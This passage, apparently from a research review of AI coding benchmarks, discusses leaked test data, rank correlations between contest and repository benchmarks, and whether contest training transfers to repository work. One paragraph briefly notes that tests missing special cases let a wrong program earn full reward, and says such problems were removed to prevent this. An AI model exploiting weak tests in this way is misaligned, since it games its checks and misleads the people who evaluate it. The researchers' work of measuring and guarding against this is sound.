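| Qwen2.5-72B, issue resolution | 11.3% | 9.3% |
| Best system on SWE-bench-Live, issue resolution | 43.2% | 19.25% |

The GPT-4o figures come from *Perish or Flourish?* (2026), which compares the model's scores on problems from before and after the end of its training data. Its scores in OCaml and Haskell, which are much rarer in training data, were low on the older problems and didn't fall on the newer ones. That suggests the newer problems weren't simply harder, although a low score has less room to fall.

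*Test of Time* (2025) describes a further check on 400 LiveCodeBench problems. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had scored clearly lower on the problems published after their training data ended. When the researchers had o4-mini reword all the problems so that the same algorithms still solved them, the drop disappeared. This fits the idea that the models had recognised the older problems by their wording. It also means that if a benchmark maker uses a model to rewrite old problems, the absence of a drop doesn't prove that nothing leaked.

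Newer models may rely less on memory here as well. *InteractBench* (2026) reports no sudden drop in scores by problem year for six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on contest problems that don't reveal all the information at the start. But each point on its curves is an average over all problems from a given year onwards, which turns a sudden drop into a gradual slope, so the test could easily miss one.

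In *SWE-rebench*, Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) continuously collect recently resolved issues for repository tasks, using an earlier, Python-only version of the pipeline behind SWE-rebench V2. They run every model five times in the same simple harness, and their leaderboard marks any result on issues older than the model.

The DeepSeek and Qwen figures in the table compare scores on Verified with scores on SWE-rebench tasks from March and April 2025. DeepSeek's March model beat its December model by 4.5 points on Verified but did no better on the fresh tasks. Variation between runs could hide a gain of two or three points on the fresh tasks, but a buyer who looked only at Verified would have expected a clear improvement.

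*SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) introduces a similar benchmark, SWE-bench-Live. The table shows the best results with the same settings, 43.2% on SWE-bench and 19.25% on the fresh tasks.

These falls can't all be due to leaked answers. The fresh tasks come from different projects, and nobody has screened them by hand as OpenAI's reviewers screened Verified, so more of them may be unfair or impossible. Badertdinov and colleagues trained a model to imitate those reviewers. It agreed with them on whether an issue was clear in 79% of cases, but always giving the more common answer would have agreed in 80%. On whether the tests were fair, the model agreed in 67% of cases, against 56% for always giving the more common answer. Automatic screening of this quality will leave many faulty tasks in.

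A task that is new to today's models may be in next year's training data, so testers have to keep replacing tasks. Scores from different months then come from different tests.

### Private, expert-written and repaired tasks

Private tasks, such as those that Deng and colleagues held back from SWE-Bench Pro, take longer to leak, but outsiders can't check them for faults. OpenAI's audit covered only the public tasks, and the private ones may well have similar problems. Testers also have to send private tasks to an AI company's servers to test its models, unless they can run the models themselves.

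OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write benchmark tasks specifically for testing models, so that the instructions and tests match from the start. DeepSWE follows this approach. Writing new tasks should remove the faults that come from reusing old tests, but experts make their own mistakes. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues argue that experts are the least likely to spell out their assumptions, because they take so much for granted. Although experts contributed the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2, its maintainers proposed changes to 22 of them.

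*Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes how a benchmark's maintainers used an automated audit to find faults, reviewed the suggested repairs and released the ones they accepted as version 2.1. The paper proposes maintaining benchmarks after release, as developers maintain programs. A repaired task can break again, for example if it depends on an online service that later changes. Scores from before and after a repair aren't comparable, because a model tested on the old version may have failed tasks that no model could have passed.

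## Whether the same models lead on both kinds of test

If contest problems and repository tasks drew on the same ability, models would rank in roughly the same order on both. The two rankings agree fairly well across a broad mix of old and new models, but they often differ among the strongest current ones. Both findings can be true because a correlation depends heavily on which models are included.

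### A rank correlation worked by hand

*Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin and colleagues, NVIDIA, 2026) lists the scores of ten publicly available models on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1. Neither is a contest-style benchmark, but the scores make a convenient example.

Spearman's rank correlation uses only the order of the scores. Each model gets a rank on each test, and tied models each get the average of the ranks they would otherwise fill. The difference between a model's two ranks is d.

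| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Rank | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.6% | 1 | 78.7% | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 79.0% | 2 | 78.7% | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Hy3 | 78.0% | 3 | 63.3% | 3 | 0 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3% | 4 | 34.8% | 8 | 16 |
| Nemotron-Ultra | 70.7% | 5 | 53.9% | 4 | 1 |
| Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B | 69.2% | 6 | 48.3% | 5 | 1 |
| Nemotron-Super | 60.5% | 7 | 38.6% | 7 | 0 |
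| GLM-4.5-Air | 57.6% | 8 | 23.6% | 9 | 1 |
| Gemma-4-26B-IT | 52.0% | 9 | 39.0% | 6 | 9 |
| Nemotron-Nano | 38.8% | 10 | 6.7% | 10 | 0 |

For n models, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The d² column adds up to 28.5, so ρ = 1 − 171/990, or about 0.83. That is high, but single models can change it a lot. Kimi-K2-Thinking accounts for more than half of that sum, and the correlation among the other nine models is 0.95.

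Two tests with the same format agree even more closely. For these ten models, the rank correlation between SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual is 0.96. But ranks don't show how large the differences in score are. Gemma-4-26B-IT scores 52.0% on Verified and 17.3% on Multilingual, yet it drops only one place, from ninth to tenth.

### Evidence for a common ability

Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* sorts 15 benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, and compares them. The median rank correlation is 0.79 between two benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between two in different categories. So models' ranking on a mathematics benchmark often predicts their ranking on a coding benchmark nearly as well as their ranking on another coding benchmark would.

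These medians don't compare contest and repository tests directly, because both kinds would fall into the coding category. Some of the correlations behind them may also rest on very few models, since Epoch AI required each pair of benchmarks to have only five models in common. Two unrelated rankings of five models have a correlation of 0.8 or more about one time in 15.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal-component analysis to a table of models' benchmark scores. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmarks that captures as much of the variation among models as possible, then further sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, that capture as much as possible of what remains. The first component accounts for about half of the variation. Its main weights are all positive and fairly similar: 0.30 for a benchmark of graduate-level science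 questions, 0.29 for the coding exercises in Aider Polyglot, 0.25 for the easier tiers of FrontierMath and 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified. A model that does well on one of these therefore tends to do well on the others.

The next component separates agentic work from vision and very hard mathematics. It has large positive weights on tests of office work, using a computer desktop and playing the factory-building game Factorio, and large negative weights on two tests of visual understanding and FrontierMath's hardest tier. Four Claude Sonnet models and Claude Opus 4 score highest on this component, and GPT-5 and several other OpenAI models score lowest.

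That pattern suggests that a model can be strong at long tasks with tools but weaker at hard, self-contained problems, or the reverse, which is roughly the difference between repository tasks and contests. But the component is barely larger than the ones Epoch AI got from random data of the same shape, and neither SWE-bench Verified nor any contest-programming benchmark has one of its largest weights. Many models also lacked scores on some benchmarks, and Epoch AI filled the gaps using the scores of similar models, which may have made the general component look stronger than it is.

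Later results point the same way. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares each Claude model's general score with its scores on software-engineering and mathematics benchmarks. The software-engineering score has been higher than the general score in most generations. The mathematics score used to be clearly lower, but for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 it is within a point of the general score. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) rebuilds Epoch AI's index with four abilities instead of one, and agentic capability emerges as a separate ability.

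Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large general component. Models may have one underlying ability that improves everything, or companies may be working on every ability at once because customers want them all. Scores would rise together in both cases, so the correlations can't show which is right.

### Evidence that the rankings differ

Yu and colleagues wanted to know which pretrained model (base model) is worth an expensive round of post-training. They couldn't rely on running base models on SWE-bench Verified because most can't operate a harness, and five of the six they tried solved nothing. They instead compared ten base models' scores on short coding tests with the same models' SWE-bench Verified scores after post-training.

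| Test taken by the base model | What it requires | Rank correlation with the post-trained model's SWE-bench Verified score |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Write a short function | −0.394 |
| MBPP | Write a short function | 0.091 |
| CRUXEval-I | Find an input that gives a certain output | 0.394 |
| LiveCodeBench | Solve a contest problem | 0.455 |
| CRUXEval-O | Predict a program's output | 0.758 |
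| RepoBench XFirst | Complete a line that uses code from another file | 0.830 |

The test closest to repository work is the best predictor, the function-writing tests are the worst, and LiveCodeBench falls in between. CRUXEval-O is an exception, as it predicts well without involving a repository. This may be because contest and repository tasks both require working out what code does when it runs.

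The 0.455 is the correlation between a base model's LiveCodeBench score and the SWE-bench Verified score of a later, post-trained version of that model. None of these figures compares two scores of the same finished model. Each company post-trains its models in its own way, and post-training can raise one kind of score much more than another, so the two scores might correlate more or less strongly across finished models than 0.455 suggests.

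To check how much differences in post-training matter, Yu and colleagues ran a small test in which they trained three of the base models on the same worked examples for the same number of steps and tested them in the same harness. The models scored 28.5%, 53.1% and 61.2%, which ranks them in the same order as the companies' own releases. This is some evidence that the base model influences the ranking, but with only three models, a random order would match one time in six.

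They attribute the weak results for the function-writing tests to the narrow range of scores. On MBPP, the ten base models all scored between 67.2% and 86.0%, while their post-trained versions ranged from 38.8% to 80.6% on SWE-bench Verified. A test on which all the models score similarly can't rank them when their post-trained versions differ by about 40 points. But the range on RepoBench was even narrower, from 73.2% to 82.8%, and it had the highest correlation of the six, so the content of a test must matter too.

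Their own experiments support that reading. They replayed strong agents' successful attempts at DeepSWE tasks and ran the hidden tests after every code change to find the decisive step, the edit after which the tests first passed. They then measured the probability each of the ten base models assigned to that edit, given everything the agent had done before it. The resulting ranking of the models had a correlation of 0.964 with their ranking by later SWE-bench Verified scores. Averaging over all steps instead gave a correlation of 0.915, though the difference is small for a sample of ten models.

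*EDIT-Bench* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests finished models on requests that developers typed into a code editor while working, such as "fix this" with a few lines highlighted. It turns 109 of these requests into testable problems and translates them to get 540 problems in five human languages. The model is given one file to edit, so the task lies somewhere between a contest problem and issue resolution.

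Across the 17 models with scores on both EDIT-Bench and SWE-bench, the Pearson correlation, which uses scores instead of ranks, was only 0.32. If the two tests were unrelated, a value that far from zero would arise by chance about one time in five. EDIT-Bench agreed no better with Aider Polyglot (0.24), so the low correlation with SWE-bench doesn't show a gap specific to small edits and repository work. Chi and colleagues suggest that vague requests from real users and the form of the task explain part of the difference. EDIT-Bench has only 109 distinct problems, so chance also affects the order of models with similar scores.

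### How the choice of models changes a correlation

The correlation between two tests depends on which models are included. Epoch AI gives the example of METR's time-horizon measure, which covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any test will rank GPT-2 XL below Claude Opus 4.5, so any two tests that include both will appear to agree. Benchmarks that cover only recent models don't have such easy comparisons.

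A standard formula in statistics gives the size of the effect. Suppose two tests have a correlation of r across all models, and a buyer looks only at models whose scores on one test are spread u times as widely as the whole group's. If the relation between the tests follows a straight line with the same scatter everywhere, the correlation within the smaller group is

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

A correlation of 0.8 falls to 0.55 with half the spread and to 0.32 with a quarter of it. It falls because the large differences in ability that made the two tests agree are gone, although the tests still measure the same things as before. In the worked example, the correlation also falls, from 0.83 across all ten models to 0.4 among the five that rank fourth to eighth on SWE-bench Verified.

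The choice of models can turn a positive correlation between two benchmarks into a negative one. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) studied a public leaderboard that includes MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories. The rank correlation between the two was about +0.5 across all 4,576 models on the leaderboard, but −0.64 among 188 better-known models with more detailed results.

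Sha and Zhao attribute most of the reversal to model size. The full leaderboard ranges from very small models to large ones, and larger models tend to do better on both tests. But size can't explain all of it, because the correlation among the 188 models hardly changed when they controlled for size. They suspect that the way these models were selected or trained also plays a part. Someone choosing among similar models could find that those better at math are usually worse at reading stories, even though the two scores tend to rise together across the whole leaderboard.

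Small samples add a lot of uncertainty. An approximate 95% interval for a correlation r comes from converting it to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), adding and subtracting 1.96/√(n − 3), and converting the results back. For ten models, the amount to add and subtract is 0.74, which is large:

| Result | Correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| RepoBench, 10 models | 0.83 | 0.42 to 0.96 |
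| LiveCodeBench, 10 models | 0.455 | −0.25 to 0.84 |
| HumanEval, 10 models | −0.394 | −0.82 to 0.31 |
| EDIT-Bench, 17 models | 0.32 | −0.19 to 0.69 |

Epoch AI's median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories is inside every interval except HumanEval's, and models score so close to the maximum on HumanEval that their ranking there means little. These weak correlations are therefore mostly compatible with a strong common ability, but they are equally compatible with almost none, and ten models are too few to tell which is true.

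### Strong models that change places

Vals AI tests many models itself on both kinds of benchmark, which removes differences between testers. Its *IOI* benchmark gives models 18 problems from three years of the olympiad. They can compile and test their programs in a coding harness but get no feedback from the official tests. Its *LiveCodeBench* requires a Python program for each problem. On its SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, nearly all the models run in mini-SWE-agent.

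The order of some leading models is very different on the three:

| Model | IOI | LiveCodeBench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.2% | 82.6% | 96.2% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 68.9% | 87.9% | 85.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 67.8% | 88.7% | 80.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 51.6% | 87.5% | 96.4% |
| Grok 4.6 | 47.6% | 88.2% | 95.6% |

Qwen 3.8 Max beats DeepSeek V4 Pro by 17 points on the olympiad problems but trails it by 11 on SWE-bench Verified. Similarly, Gemini 3.7 Flash beats Grok 4.6 by 20 points on the olympiad problems but trails it by 15 on SWE-bench Verified. The SWE-bench gaps amount to 54 and 74 of the 500 tasks, too many to be due to chance. The olympiad gaps are only three or four problems each, so another run could shrink them. Leaked answers may also have raised some SWE-bench scores more than others.

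Twenty models, all fairly recent, appear on all three leaderboards. Their rank correlation is 0.42 between IOI and SWE-bench Verified, −0.08 between LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench Verified, and 0.13 between LiveCodeBench and IOI. The last figure is surprising because both of those tests use contest problems. With 20 models, the intervals around all three figures are wide, but these results don't show that the two contest tests agree better with each other than with the repository test.

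The LiveCodeBench ranking probably differs from the others because these models' scores on it are so close, between 80.5% and 89.5%. When scores are this high and close, faulty tests and how much work a model does on each answer can affect its rank as much as skill. GPT-5.6 Sol used about 3,800 tokens per LiveCodeBench problem, fewer than most models near it in the ranking, and came 52nd. It came fifth on the olympiad problems, where it could test its programs.

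LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench Verified rank models much more similarly when weaker and older models are included. Their rank correlation is about 0.5 across the 75 or so models on both leaderboards, compared with −0.08 across the 20 recent ones.

Even so, some models in the larger group score very differently on the two tests. GPT OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, scores 83.2% on LiveCodeBench and 33.6% on SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 scores 41.2% and 66.6%. A buyer who wanted an inexpensive model for repairing code and looked only at LiveCodeBench would have picked GPT OSS 120B, which resolves about half as many SWE-bench Verified issues as Claude Haiku 4.5.

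The newest models also rank differently on the two kinds of test, at least where the tests are still hard enough to separate them. On the olympiad problems, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra both score 100%, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 95.1%. On Cognition's FrontierCode 2.0, Claude Opus 5.5 leads, GPT-6 Astra comes next and Gemini 4 Argon is far behind.

On Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, Claude Opus 5.5 ranks first with 87.64% and GPT-6 Astra second with 87.27%, a difference too small to matter in practice. But Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra are 16.5 points apart on FrontierCode, a gap that buyers would have had no reason to expect from the two models' perfect olympiad scores alone.

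## Whether training on contest problems improves repository work

AI companies train their models heavily on contest problems, which are plentiful and easy to mark automatically. If this training also makes models better at working in existing projects, people who maintain software have reason to welcome higher contest scores. Several companies have published a model's contest and repository scores from before and after such training. Repository scores usually rise too, though often by less, and most of these comparisons involve other changes besides the contest training. In the experiment that comes closest to isolating contest training, it had almost no effect on repository work.

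### Rewarding the programs that pass

Reinforcement learning on contest problems doesn't need example solutions. The model writes several programs for the same problem, software runs each one on the problem's tests, and the training algorithm makes programs like those that pass more likely.

Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, describe how they did this at NVIDIA with a family of small models. They used about 9,800 contest problems, and the model wrote eight programs for each. A program earned a reward of 1 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. An algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) then turned each reward r into an advantage, which compares an answer with the others to the same problem:

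A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

If two of the eight programs pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each failing answer gets about −0.6. The algorithm then trains the model to make the two passing answers, including the reasoning before each program, more likely and the other six less likely.

If all eight answers pass or all eight fail, the model learns nothing from the problem because no answer is better than the rest. Mehta and colleagues calculate that this happens 43% of the time when each answer has a 10% chance of passing (0.1⁸ + 0.9⁸). Wang and colleagues therefore removed problems that a small model solved in all eight attempts and problems that a much stronger model failed in all eight. They also removed problems whose tests missed special cases, because a wrong program that passes earns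 the same reward as a correct one.

### Habits that could carry over

This kind of training changes how a model works as well as how often it succeeds. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked examples, on problems in mathematics, coding and logic. During training, R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer, and it increasingly went back over its steps and tried other approaches.

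*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a more specific habit in OpenAI's model o3. When an answer was hard to check, o3 often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, ran both on small inputs and compared the results. For the problem of counting runs that sum to k, the slow program would add up every run in a short list. The comparison would quickly expose a fast program whose table lacked its initial entry for zero.

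Both habits should help in repository work, because in many failed attempts at DeepSWE the model tested only the cases its code already handled. But o3 can write the slow program only because the problem statement fully defines the right answer, and an issue in an existing project often doesn't.

Contest training also gives a model no practice in searching a project or editing its files, and very little in reading long inputs. Wang and colleagues had trouble with long inputs when they later trained their models to repair code in repositories. Models that started with up to 24,000 tokens of input per task performed worse than models that started with up to 16,000 and increased to 24,000 later.

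Researchers also disagree about how much new ability reinforcement learning adds. Mehta and colleagues cite Yue and colleagues (2025), who argue that much of the improvement in pass@1 comes from models more reliably producing solutions they could already find occasionally. A model that improves on contest problems this way may gain little that it can use elsewhere.

### From DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-R1

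DeepSeek released V3, a general chat model, in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on the same pretrained model, a month later. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 did better than 51.6% of human competitors on Codeforces and resolved 42.0% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. R1 did better than 96.3% of competitors and resolved 49.2%. DeepSeek may have calculated the two Codeforces percentages differently, but the contest gain is clearly much larger than the repository gain.

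*DeepSeek-R1* also gives scores for R1-Zero and for three intermediate versions of R1:

| Version | What DeepSeek had just added | Codeforces rating | LiveCodeBench | SWE-bench Verified | Aider Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 1444 | 50.0% | 43.2% | 12.2% |
| R1-Dev1 | A small set of worked examples | 1534 | 57.5% | 39.6% | 6.7% |
| R1-Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems | 1687 | 63.5% | 44.6% | 25.6% |
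| R1-Dev3 | More examples, some from software engineering | 1746 | 64.6% | 45.6% | 44.8% |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning and general requests | 2029 | 65.9% | 49.2% | 53.3% |

The step from Dev1 to Dev2 is the most informative, because DeepSeek added only reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. Scores rose by 6.0 points on LiveCodeBench and 5.0 on SWE-bench Verified, but part of the SWE-bench Verified gain made up for an earlier drop, since Dev1 had scored below R1-Zero. Compared with R1-Zero, Dev2 was 13.5 points better on LiveCodeBench and only 1.4 points better on SWE-bench Verified. The reasoning problems also included mathematics and logic, so the remaining gain can't be credited to contest programming alone.

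The Aider Polyglot results show that a contest rating can be a poor predictor of performance on other coding tasks. The benchmark consists of programming exercises in several languages, which the model must solve by editing files. R1-Zero did better than 80% of human competitors on Codeforces but solved only 12.2% of these exercises. The score rose to 44.8% at Dev3, which DeepSeek attributes to the additional examples, including the software-engineering ones.

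DeepSeek attributes the small repository gain to having done little reinforcement learning on software-engineering tasks, which take so long to mark that they slow training down. It said it would address this in later versions, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports training on 24,667 repository tasks built from real GitHub issues. V3.2 resolved 73.1% of SWE-bench Verified, 24 points more than R1, while its Codeforces rating rose to 2386. The gain on SWE-bench Verified fits DeepSeek's explanation, but it can't all be attributed to the repository tasks because the pretrained model and the harness had also changed.

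The choice of harness may have favored R1. DeepSeek tested V3, and presumably R1, in Agentless, a fixed procedure in which the model finds the faulty files and then writes a repair. *Skywork-SWE* (2025) lists results for both models in OpenHands, where the model works as an agent and chooses its own steps and tools. There V3 resolved 32.4% and R1 34.0%, a difference of about eight tasks. A March 2025 update of V3, which doesn't reason at length before answering, resolved 38.8%. Long reasoning may help most when the harness turns a repository task into a few self-contained questions, much like contest problems.

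### OpenAI's reasoning models

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* covers a longer series of models. OpenAI simulated Codeforces contests that took place after the models' training data ended. It also tested most of the models on SWE-bench Verified and HackerRank Astra, which has 65 tasks that involve building features across several files with web frameworks such as React and Django.

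| Model | Codeforces rating | SWE-bench Verified, gain over the model above | HackerRank Astra, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | – | 50.9% |
| o1-preview | 1258 | +8.1 points | 60.9% |
| o1 | 1673 | +8.6 points | 63.9% |
| o3 (early checkpoint) | 2724 | +22.8 points | – |

OpenAI concludes that better reasoning carries over from contests to real software work. Each rise in the contest rating came with a rise in the repository score, and the gains are much larger than DeepSeek's. The results on Astra are less impressive, since o1 leads o1-preview by about two tasks.

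But the series doesn't isolate the effect of contest training. OpenAI presents o1 as a general reasoning model, and the paper doesn't specify which tasks o3 trained on, which may have included repository tasks. OpenAI also used much more computing power to train o3 than o1. The models also differed in their experience with tools. OpenAI had not trained o1-preview to run code or edit files, so it used Agentless for the SWE-bench test. The scores may have risen together because OpenAI was improving many things at once, which is also one of Epoch AI's explanations for why benchmark scores correlate.

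### Contest specialists without repository scores

OpenAI and DeepSeek have each built a specialist version of a general model, which would allow a cleaner comparison. OpenAI made o1-ioi, its entry in the 2024 informatics olympiad, by continuing o1's reinforcement learning with an emphasis on hard programming problems and C++. The extra training raised the Codeforces rating from 1673 to 1807. Generating many programs for each problem and picking the most promising ones raised it to 2214.

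Only the first 134 points came from training the model, so only those could reflect an ability that carries over to other work. OpenAI's paper reports SWE-bench and Astra scores for o1 but not for o1-ioi.

DeepSeek trained its specialist, V3.2-Speciale, only on reasoning problems, without the agent tasks used to train V3.2, and penalised long answers less. Speciale reached a Codeforces rating of 2701 using about 77,000 tokens per problem, while V3.2 reached 2386 using about 42,000. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports no repository score for Speciale. DeepSeek (2025) also released it without support for tools, so customers couldn't measure one in an ordinary agent harness. The release note recommends V3.2 for everyday use, which suggests that DeepSeek didn't expect Speciale to replace it.

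### Measuring the contest stage on its own

Wang and colleagues come closer to a controlled experiment because they trained their models in stages and tested them after each one. They trained two versions of a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and one with 14 billion. By current standards these are very small. All three models first learned from worked examples and then went through the same five stages of reinforcement learning. The table shows the average change in score across the three models:

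| Stage, in order | LiveCodeBench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that people prefer | +10.1 points | +3.2 points |
| Following precise instructions | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Mathematics | +0.9 | +1.2 |
| Contest programming | +3.1 | +0.6 |
| Repairing code in repositories | −0.1 | +4.8 |

The contest stage raised all three models' LiveCodeBench scores by 2.4 to 4.1 points. Their SWE-bench Verified scores changed by +0.8, +1.0 and −0.1 points, which is too little to distinguish from ordinary variation between tests. The repository stage raised SWE-bench Verified scores by 3.5 to 5.6 points and left LiveCodeBench scores almost unchanged.

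Surprisingly, the first stage improved repository work far more than the contest stage did. In the first stage, a separate model trained on human preferences scored answers to general requests, from which Wang and colleagues had removed mathematics and contest problems. They think this stage helped because the models became less wordy and repetitive, and so more often finished their reasoning within the length limit. A model's contest and repository scores can therefore rise together without any contest practice, which is another reason to be careful with the OpenAI and DeepSeek comparisons.

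The finished 14-billion-parameter model learned from worked examples by DeepSeek-R1-0528, an updated R1 with 671 billion parameters. It scored slightly higher than that model on the contest problems in LiveCodeBench (74.6% to 73.3%) but resolved fewer of the repository issues in SWE-bench Verified (43.1% to 57.6%).

There are several reasons not to read the result as proof that contest training never helps:

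- Larger models might generalise better from the same practice.
- Wang and colleagues used a version of Agentless, so the experiment says nothing about agents that search a project and run its tests.
- The models had already learned from about 250,000 worked examples of repository tasks, which may have covered much of what contest practice could have added.
- The contest stage was short, and its effect on contest scores was modest. If a fifth of every contest gain carried over, the results would look about the same as they do.

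A more decisive test would train two copies of the same large general model with equal computing power, one on contest problems and the other on general requests. Comparing the copies over several runs in an agent harness would show what the contest problems contributed.

### Practice without tools

Contest practice usually involves neither an existing project nor any tools. Some experiments help to show which of the two matters more.

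*Kimi-Dev* (2025), from Moonshot AI, describes a model first trained on repository tasks in the Agentless style, which separates finding a bug from repairing it. The researchers conclude that this taught the model reusable skills, including finding bugs, repairing code and reflecting on its own work, and that the model then needed less training to work as an agent. This suggests that practice without tools can prepare a model for work with tools, at least if the practice uses real projects.

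The benefit may be small for a model that already has plenty of agent training. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), NVIDIA researchers compared training on examples of agents at work with training on those examples plus Agentless ones. Adding the Agentless examples raised pass@1 on SWE-bench Verified from 48.9% to 49.9%, or about five tasks, and pass@4 from 62.8% to 65.2%. The researchers called this an improvement and used 389,000 Agentless examples alongside 125,000 agent examples in the final training.

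Practice with tools can also improve repository work when the training tasks involve no software engineering. Mehta and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment, their group trained a model on long office tasks that required several tools, and its score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. This gain was larger than the one Wang and colleagues got from their contest stage, although the model and the benchmark were different. Keeping track of a long task and using tools well seem to be skills in their own right, and solving a contest problem in one answer doesn't exercise them.

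Contest training would give a model much more practice at managing long tasks if the model wrote, ran and corrected its programs over several hours, as OpenAI's system did at the 2026 AtCoder finals, instead of giving a single answer. The model would still get no practice at fitting its code into a project that other people wrote.

### Anthropic's opposite choice

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when many AI companies were competing on mathematics and contest scores. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* says the company "optimized somewhat less for math and computer science competition problems" and focused on the tasks businesses use models for. It also reports the best result up to then on SWE-bench Verified. The commentary *Time to Welcome Claude 3.7* judged the model especially good for coding but "less of a reasoning model" than o1, o3 and R1.

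The contrast was still visible in a later model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* compares Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5:

| Model | Codeforces rating | LiveCodeBench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1480 | 64.0% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 2537 | 84.5% | 74.9% |

By the Codeforces formula, GPT-5 would solve a problem rated 2000 about 96% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 5% of the time. Yet Claude was slightly better at resolving issues on SWE-bench Verified, so a model didn't need to be strong at contests to be among the best on that benchmark.

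This doesn't show that less contest training made Anthropic's models better at repository work. Nobody outside the company knows how the same model would have done with more contest training, and Anthropic presumably put the effort it saved into tasks closer to software work. The choice to train less on contests may also have been temporary, since Claude Opus 5.5 is among the leaders on both kinds of test.

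## Whether training on repository tasks improves other coding abilities

Developers who post-train a model on issue resolution hope it will also get better at other work, such as finishing a half-written function. One team found almost no benefit outside issue resolution, while several others found gains on nearly everything they tested. The teams used different models and training methods, but much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in how closely their tests resembled the training.

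### Seven models trained to resolve issues

Shibaev and colleagues studied seven public models that other groups had post-trained on issue resolution, mostly on recordings of agents doing the work. Those groups reported that the training raised the models' SWE-bench Verified scores by 13 to 33 points. Shibaev and colleagues asked whether it also made the models better at other work on Django, the project that supplies almost half of that benchmark's tasks. If the training had taught the models something general about working in a codebase, they should have improved at that work too.

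They built three kinds of task from 359 methods (functions that belong to a class) in a 2022 version of Django:

- In method generation, the model gets a source file with the body of one method missing and a description of what the method should do. It writes the body.
- In method completion, the model gets the file up to about halfway through a method, with no added description, and writes the rest.
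- In program repair, the model gets a file with one broken method and the error output from Django's tests. It has to work out which method is broken and fix it.

The researchers found the tests that check a given method by replacing its body with `return None` and noting which of Django's tests then failed. A model's answer had to pass all of those tests. They also ran the models on 341 LiveCodeBench problems. Each model gave one answer per task, in a single reply, without a harness.

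The table shows the scores of the three starting models and the change in points for five of the seven trained ones:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Method generation | Method completion | Program repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 7.0% | 64.1% | 60.2% | 47.4% | 28.2% |
| → OpenHands LM 32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
| → SWE-agent-LM-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
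| → R2EGym-32B-Agent | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 1.8% | 52.9% | 51.0% | 17.8% | 15.2% |
| → SWE-agent-LM-7B | +13.4 | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.0% | 67.4% | 43.5% | 46.8% | 61.0% |
| → DeepSWE-Preview | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |

Across seven models and four tests, scores fell in 18 of the 28 comparisons and rose in ten. No model improved on all four tests, and only DeepSWE-Preview (unrelated to the DeepSWE benchmark) improved on three.

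Six of the seven models improved at method generation, each by less than five points. Only one improved at completion and only one at repair. The repair result is surprising, because fixing a broken method with the help of an error message seems very similar to resolving an issue.

Most of the drop in scores came from SWE-agent-LM-7B and OpenHands LM 32B, which sometimes ignored instructions about how to present an answer. SWE-agent-LM-7B often wrapped its code in tags, as agents do, and the marking software couldn't read it. The other five models lost an average of only 1.6 points on the Django tasks and 0.2 points on LiveCodeBench. With one run per model, losses that small could be chance. So the experiment is good evidence that the training didn't help with these tasks, but weaker evidence that it usually does harm.

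Shibaev and colleagues looked at the Django tasks that a starting model had solved and its trained version had not. In 47.2% of these cases the answer had a formatting or parsing error, and in the other 52.8% the code itself was wrong. The 52.8% overstates how much ability the models lost, because any retraining will make some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right.

### The same task inside a harness

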